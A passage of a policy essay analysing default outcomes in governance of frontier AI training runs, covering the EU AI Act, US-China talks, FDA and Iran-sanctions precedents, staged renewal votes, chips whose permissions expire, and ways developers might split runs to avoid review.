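The EU's AI Act, unlike the three drafts, is in force. It has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter ones for those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that it will. The Commission may hear about a run while it is still going, but the developer does not need its permission to continue.

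Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Member states don't vote on these requests or on the steps and fines described below. The Commission can ask for measures against a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated grounds for concern. It can first open a dialogue with the developer, accept commitments from it and make them binding. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

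These powers cover models on the market, and the Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model's release. If the Commission withdrew a model, the company could keep training its successor. One possible exception is that developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks from development as well as use, so the Commission might ask for safeguards that affect the further training of a model already on sale. The Act contains no express power to halt a training run, and a company ordered to halt one would probably challenge the order.

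The Commission's situation is nearly the opposite of the one it faced with glyphosate, when it had to decide by a fixed date. An AI model needs no approval and stays on sale until the Commission acts, and the Commission has no deadline for acting. If officials are divided or lack evidence, the model stays on sale. The Commission has even less power over training, where the default is whatever the company has chosen.

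### International talks

The closest thing to treaty talks is a dialogue between the United States and China. In September, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments would meet by November. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun. It includes a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and Bessent expected them to share ways of testing advanced models before release.

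The arrangement has no enforcement or verification mechanism, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) noted before the November meeting. It also sets no default for a training run in progress. If a Chinese run caused an alarming incident, Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington, but Beijing and the company would still decide what to do about the run. The path MIRI sketches towards its treaty includes secure channels between officials in its second step, along with advance notice of major training runs, and negotiations on limits come after that.

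Trump and Xi also met in China in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause on advanced AI development. A law imposing one would have its own endogenous status quo, because without an expiry clause, ending the pause would take another act of Congress.

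Negotiations also have a reversion point, which is currently continued training. A government that benefits from training loses nothing by prolonging the talks. Under a separate proposal from Forethought, the United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed certain capability thresholds, and would invite other countries to draft treaties. The time limit should make the pause easier for the United States to accept, for the same reason that bloc B accepted a pause that lapsed. But training becomes the default again when the month ends, so a country that dislikes the drafts can wait for the pause to expire. Forethought thinks the plan could be feasible if countries agreed quickly enough, but is unsure whether enforcement and the technical details would work.

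### The defaults side by side

The table gives the most literal reading of each text. "If nobody can agree" means that no motion gets enough votes.

| | If nobody can agree | Who must gather votes | To halt | To resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI, run in progress | Run continues | Members who want a halt | Simple majority (the US alone); perhaps one founder with a kill switch | Simple majority; perhaps also six of nine founders, to decrypt the weights |
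| Centralized US project, run in progress | Run continues | Nobody | One staff member, or the President | A supermajority of the board, if the project adopts the suggestion |
| Centralized US project, between stages | Project waits | Those who want to go on | No vote | Safety case and a supermajority of the board |
| Draft superintelligence treaty, above 10²⁴ operations | Run is illegal | Those who want to train | No vote | Consensus of the US and China |
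| Draft superintelligence treaty, approved smaller run | Run continues | Nobody; the technical body decides | Order from the technical body, unless the US or China vetoes it | Decision of the technical body, unless the US or China vetoes it |
| EU AI Act | Run continues | The Commission, for limits on sale only | No express power | Up to the company |

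## Can a training run be made to stop unless it is renewed?

Most AI laws and proposals let an approved run continue until somebody acts to stop it. In two other fields, American drug regulation and UN sanctions on Iran, governments put the burden of acting on the people who wanted to go ahead.

### Sixty days to object

Clarke's *50 Years Ago* describes how the US Food and Drug Administration approved drugs under a 1938 law. A company could start selling a drug sixty days after filing an application, without explicit approval, if the agency did not object.

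In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already widely used in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined. Her supervisors expected no problems with a sleeping pill, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), but Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was inadequate. On 10 November, just as the sixty-day review period ran out, she wrote to the company that its animal and human studies were incomplete and that it had not examined long-term safety, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. A company had to resubmit an incomplete application with more data, which started another sixty days. Kelsey kept finding the data insufficient, and in 1961 reports began to link thalidomide to severe birth defects. Thousands of children in Europe were born with damaged arms and legs.

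Kelsey could keep the drug off the market only by meeting every deadline. If she had been ill that November and nobody had covered for her, the company could have begun selling it. The FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments* counts about 13,000 new drug applications by 1962, or roughly two for every working day since the law passed, so reviewers had many chances to miss a deadline.

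The 1962 amendments gave the FDA 180 days to act on a new drug application and ended automatic approval. A drug now needed a positive decision, so it stayed off the market if the reviewer was too overworked or undecided to approve it.

The new default might not have stopped thalidomide by itself. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* points out that the FDA was still reviewing the drug when news of its harm arrived, and might well have approved it later. It quotes two drug researchers who thought the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market, partly because laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the harm. Waiting helped because evidence came from patients already taking the drug in other countries. A committee that halts a training run can't count on such evidence, and may have to produce its own by testing the checkpoint.

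The 1962 law also covers only the first decision. Once the FDA has approved a drug, the company can generally keep selling it until the agency withdraws approval. A committee that copied this for AI would have to approve each run before it began, but would then need a vote to stop it.

### Sanctions that returned without a vote

The UN Security Council's rule for Iran came closer to a renewal vote. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States), Germany and the EU, and the council agreed to lift its sanctions. A resolution needs nine of the council's fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member vetoes it. If Iran had broken the deal under the normal procedure, Russia or China could have blocked new sanctions.

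Resolution 2231 reversed the default. Under the text in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), any state in the deal can notify the council of "significant non-performance". The council must then vote within thirty days on a resolution to *keep the sanctions lifted*. If no member has proposed such a resolution after ten days, the council's president must do so. Unless it passes, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day. Under this procedure, known as the snapback, Britain, France or the United States could complain and then veto the continued relief, and the sanctions would return whatever the other fourteen members wanted.

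The rule probably made the deal easier to reach. Western governments could lift the sanctions knowing they would not need Russian or Chinese votes to restore them, much as bloc B could accept a pause that A had no power to prolong. Iran was also assured that the resolution would end after ten years, on 18 October 2025, unless the sanctions had returned by then.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025. On 19 September four Security Council members voted to continue Iran's sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The default decided the outcome, even though a majority opposed the relief. If those nine had instead needed to pass new sanctions, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia or China could have vetoed the resolution.

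A week later Russia and China proposed extending the whole arrangement by six months to give diplomats more time. The proposal failed by the same vote, 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions, and the UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as having been back in force since 27 September.

Russia's representative told the council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). Iran's UN mission called the European notification void and compared it with an American attempt in 2020, when, it said, the council confirmed that the United States could not use the mechanism after leaving the deal. In a joint letter, Iran, China and Russia argued that the Europeans had stopped keeping their own commitments and so had no right to complain, according to The Free Press Journal's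 *Iran, China, Russia Write To UN Declaring Nuclear Deal With Tehran Terminated*. Britain answered that the resolution requires only a notification from a participant. If the snapback was valid, the resolution's end date never took effect; otherwise, the resolution ended on 18 October. The permanent members were still arguing about this in June 2026, when the council had to vote on whether to hold a meeting on the subject.

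Monitoring the sanctions did need votes, though. A panel of experts was supposed to report on violations, but the council never approved its members, and in September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of its mandate in a vote of 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions. Britain said that the sanctions themselves remained fully in force, but the committee that oversees them has had no chair this year and can't work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026).

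A renewal rule for AI training should avoid both problems. An accusation triggered the snapback, so the losing side could dispute whether the accuser was entitled to make it. A date or a count of operations would be a harder trigger to dispute. The sanctions formally returned without Russian or Chinese help, but enforcing them properly needs cooperation that those two countries can withhold. If a training permission lapses, halting the run should not require the cooperation of anyone who voted to continue it.

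### Permission in stages

Suppose a planned run needs 9 × 10²⁶ operations and the company's machines perform 10²⁵ a day, so the run takes 90 days. The committee could permit only the first 3 × 10²⁶, or 30 days' worth, and vote again before the company has used it up. Engineers save a checkpoint on day 23, evaluators test it for a week, and the committee meets on day 30. If six members vote to renew, they also set the next limit. Otherwise the machines save the latest weights and stop. Nobody has to order the halt, because the scheduling software is authorized to run the job only up to the current limit.

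The members who vote on day 30 have test results for the model as it was on day 23. To give them current results, the company would have to halt training on day 30 and wait for tests of the newest weights. Two such reviews, at a week each, would make the 90-day run 16% longer. A committee might accept week-old results at the first review, when the model is less capable, and require a halt at the second.

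A limit on computing tracks the model's growth, while a limit on time allows for review of risks that grow for other reasons. For example, staff may connect the unfinished model to more of the company's systems, or researchers elsewhere may discover a danger that nobody knew about when the committee last voted. A time limit also fills gaps between reviews based on computing. Models tend to improve with each multiplication of computing rather than with each fixed amount, so a committee might want a review every time the total doubles. Reviews at an eighth, a quarter and half of the planned total would fall on days 11, 23 and 45 of a 90-day run, leaving no review for the last 45 days, when the model is most capable. Adding "or after 30 days, whichever comes first" puts another review on day 75.

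Since the machines save the weights, the committee can vote later to resume. If resuming also takes six votes, the same four members can keep blocking it, so the charter should say whether the committee must reconsider after a fixed time.

### Chips that need a new signature

A company controls its own scheduling software, so governments that don't trust one another would want some assurance that everybody else's machines will stop as well. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider adding a small processor to each AI chip to enforce an agreed set of rules about what the chip may compute. A rule might prevent the chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model has passed particular safety checks.

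In the basic version of Aarne and Petrie's design, every approver must sign any change to the rules, and the chip accepts no update without these signatures. The approvers would probably be major governments or groups of governments. Each update has a lifetime, for example three months, and a clock on the chip counts it down. If no new update has arrived by the end, the chip locks. A later version might instead fall back on a "baseline" set of rules that is more restrictive but still allows small computations. Aarne and Petrie suggest lifetimes of perhaps a month at first, so that the approvers can correct mistakes quickly, and longer ones as the system matures. They would shorten the lifetimes again if AI began to develop much faster.

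The expiry date is meant to make every owner install the latest rules. It has a much larger side effect, because it sets the reversion point. If the approvers can't agree on the next update, work stops on every chip covered by the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie regard this as a problem because any single approver could refuse to sign until the others gave it what it wanted, and in the meantime everybody's chips would stop working. They would let some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules. Changing the rules would require everyone's consent.

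The fraction of approvers needed to extend the rules determines who controls the default. Suppose there are three approvers, the current rules allow large training runs, and two of the three want to forbid them. The third will not sign, so the stricter rules can't pass. If an extension takes one signature, the third approver can renew the old rules every three months and the runs can continue indefinitely, so stopping them takes all three approvers. If an extension takes two signatures, the other two can let the rules expire, which locks their own chips along with the third's. If it takes all three, any one of them can lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie note that even a majority requirement lets two approvers make demands of the third.

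They then consider the opposite view, that the veto might be good because AI development could continue only with the consent of all the major parties. This might seem reasonable to some people for a technology that could threaten humanity's existence. They think the veto would be most practical if the agreement separated the chips that companies use for research from those that run finished models. If the agreement then lapsed, new development would stop, but services that depend on existing models would continue under the baseline rules.

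This design exists only on paper. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a chip would have to judge from technical information alone whether a computation is dangerous, and that the baseline rules would be hard to build into early versions. They also think an agreement would probably be more stable if countries only proved their compliance, without chips enforcing it. Still, their proposed rule for extensions would also work for a committee that doesn't use chips for enforcement. Under that rule, members need fewer votes to keep the current terms for a while than to agree new ones.

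### Six votes or five

If four of the nine members want to halt when the permission runs out, the run halts if renewal requires six votes and continues if it requires five. The table adds a third procedure, taken from Aarne and Petrie's extensions, in which approving a full new stage requires six votes, but five members can extend the present stage once, for two weeks.

| Members who want to halt | Six votes to renew | Five votes to renew | Six to renew, five for one extension |
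|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Run continues | Run continues | Run continues |
| 4 | Run halts | Run continues | Run continues for two weeks, then halts unless a sixth member agrees |
| 5 | Run halts | Run halts | Run halts |

When all nine members vote, requiring five votes to renew is ordinary majority rule, but when some are absent, the default outcome becomes more likely. Suppose four members want to halt the run and five want to continue, but one of the five is on a plane. The run halts if continuing requires five votes, but continues if stopping does. Requiring renewal therefore matters even at a bare majority, because the members who want the run have to turn up.

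During the extension, evaluators can run the test that might persuade a sixth member, or the company can offer to remove the tasks that worry the other four. Only one extension can be allowed, because five members who could keep extending the run would never need a sixth. In the earlier example, where the estimated risk rises by a percentage point a month, requiring six votes for renewal halts the run at 4%, and requiring five halts it at 5%. With the single extension, the run halts two weeks after the risk reaches 4%.

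### Expiring permission, expiring pause

A training run stops when its permission expires and resumes when a pause on it expires. Both kinds of end date make agreement easier, as the two-bloc example showed.

A committee can use both expiring permissions and temporary pauses, but it needs a rule for whether a pause extends the permission. Suppose permission to train runs until 30 June, and on 10 June six members vote for a two-week pause. If the permission still expires on 30 June, the company loses two weeks of permitted training. Members who want the run then have an extra reason to vote against any pause, and members who oppose it have a reason to ask for pauses they don't need. Extending the permission by the length of the pause, to 14 July, removes both incentives. A permission that limits the amount of computing instead of setting an end date needs no such extension, because a paused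 run uses no computing.

Training restarts when the pause ends, even if engineers haven't fixed the fault that prompted it, unless six members extend the pause. The permission's end date limits the damage because members must vote on renewal on 14 July, whatever happened in June. Without that date, the restarted run could continue until six members agreed to stop it again.

An expiry date on a safeguard is much more dangerous than one on a permission. The limit on where boats could catch krill lapsed this way, as did the mandate of the panel meant to monitor the Iran sanctions. A committee can avoid this by making the safeguard a condition of the permission. If the company may train only while somebody outside the project tests the model every month, and the members can't agree on a tester, the permission lapses along with the tests.

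### Holding the run hostage

The main objection to renewal votes is that they let a minority demand concessions in return for its votes. Suppose each of the five members who want to continue would lose 10 units from a week's halt, and the other four would lose nothing. The five would then give up as much as 50 units between them for each week of training. The four might ask for better monitoring, but they might equally ask for a larger share of the profits or a job for a colleague.

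The objection is fair, but stop votes have the same weakness with the sides reversed, which Barry calls the offensive veto, so the choice depends on which kind of blackmail is worse. If bargaining fails under a renewal vote, the run sits idle, whereas under a stop vote the result may be an accident. Renewal by six of nine is also less exposed to blackmail than Aarne and Petrie's unanimous rule, since four members have to hold out together and any one of them can give in.

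A milder fallback reduces what a minority can extract. If the run slowed to a tenth of its speed instead of stopping, the five supporters would each lose perhaps 9 units in a week instead of 10, which hardly changes their position. If staff could keep testing the model and doing smaller research projects on the same chips, the loss might fall to 3 or 4. But a fallback that barely harms the company also gives it little reason to answer the committee's questions.

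The company can also use the threat of a stopped run to get a larger renewal than the committee wants, as Romer and Rosenthal's school superintendents did with budgets, especially if it makes its offer just before the permission expires. The committee can guard against this by letting members propose a smaller renewal and by requiring the company to submit its request and test results at least a week before the vote.

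Vacant seats cause a less obvious version of the same problem. If three of the nine seats are empty and renewal still takes six votes, every remaining member has a veto. Whoever controls appointments could then halt a run by refusing to make any, the way the dispute over chairs has immobilised the Iran committee. A charter could let members keep their seats until somebody replaces them.

### When renewal becomes a habit

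Committee members who have renewed a run five times without incident may stop reading the reports before the sixth vote. The risk grows with the number of votes, and a company with ten sizeable runs and monthly renewals would need 120 a year, more than two a week. The FDA gave thalidomide to its newest reviewer because the application looked routine, and it was only luck that she didn't treat it that way.

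Even a renewal vote that has become routine is a little safer than a stop vote. If a member grows uneasy about the run, she and three others can block renewal by withholding their votes, without anyone drafting a motion or calling a meeting. But if all nine vote yes without thinking, the run continues just as it would if stopping it required a vote.

The committee could vote less often by reviewing only runs above a certain size, or by reviewing a run when it reaches a new level of capability instead of every month. Resolution 2231 offers another model. Iran's sanctions relief continued until a participant complained, and the Security Council then had to vote to keep it. A committee could similarly let a run continue until any two members asked for a renewal vote, and then give the company three days to find six votes. Close cases would come out the same as under regular renewal, and the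 committee would not spend time on runs that worry nobody. But two members would have to notice the danger first. A charter could add a few fixed reviews so that members can't put off a vote forever.

The UN's timetable would be much too slow for a training run. According to Security Council Report (2025), an organisation that follows the council's work, participants first had up to 35 days to settle a complaint among themselves, and the council's 30 days began only after that. If both periods ran in full, a 90-day run would be nearly three quarters finished by the end of them.

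### One run or five?

If permission is granted per run, a developer can try to define its runs so that none of them needs renewal. Suppose the committee reviews every run above 10²⁶ operations. The developer trains a model for 9 × 10²⁵ operations, saves a checkpoint, and starts a "new" run from it. After five such runs, the model has had 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations of training without a review. This can also happen unintentionally, because engineers often stop training, change something and resume.

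The obvious remedy is to count computing by model instead of by run, so that a checkpoint's total includes all the computing used to make it. In the example, the second run would then cross the limit early on. If a developer trains one model on text that a much larger one wrote, it isn't clear how much of the larger model's computing should count. Counting discarded training, such as the three days that Anthropic threw away in February, is stricter, but it penalizes a company for going back to a safer checkpoint, which the committee should want it to do. A reasonable compromise is to leave discarded training out of the model's total but still report it to the committee.

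Time limits are harder to evade by splitting up training. If a project has permission for all its large-scale training until 30 June, dividing the work into more runs makes no difference. The lifetimes in Aarne and Petrie's design work this way because they apply to the chip regardless of what it is computing.

### Fallbacks that grow too lax

When a permission lapses, something must still be allowed, if only ordinary computing and small experiments. But as methods improve, experiments of the same size can produce more capable models. Aarne and Petrie discuss a system that begins by banning all large workloads and then only loosens its rules, so that owners need not fear new restrictions. They concede that better methods could eventually make computations below the original limit dangerous. A fixed fallback has the same problem as the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If methods improve by a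 factor of three each year, the fallback will soon allow models that need a renewal vote today.

At that point the renewal vote has lost most of its force, because a company that can do what it wants under the fallback doesn't need to persuade six members to renew the run. The same thing happens if the fallback allows unlimited further training of existing models, which may be where much of the improvement comes from.

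One way round this is for the fallback limit to shrink automatically, for example by two thirds a year (about 9% a month), unless members vote for a different figure. If the estimate of progress turned out to be too high, the limit would become stricter than anyone intended, and members who wanted to train would have to gather the votes to raise it. This would probably be easier than it would be for cautious members to lower a fixed limit, because the affected companies would quickly point out the mistake. The schedule has to be in the agreement from the beginning, because once a fixed limit is in place, lowering it takes the votes of members whose companies have built their business just below it.
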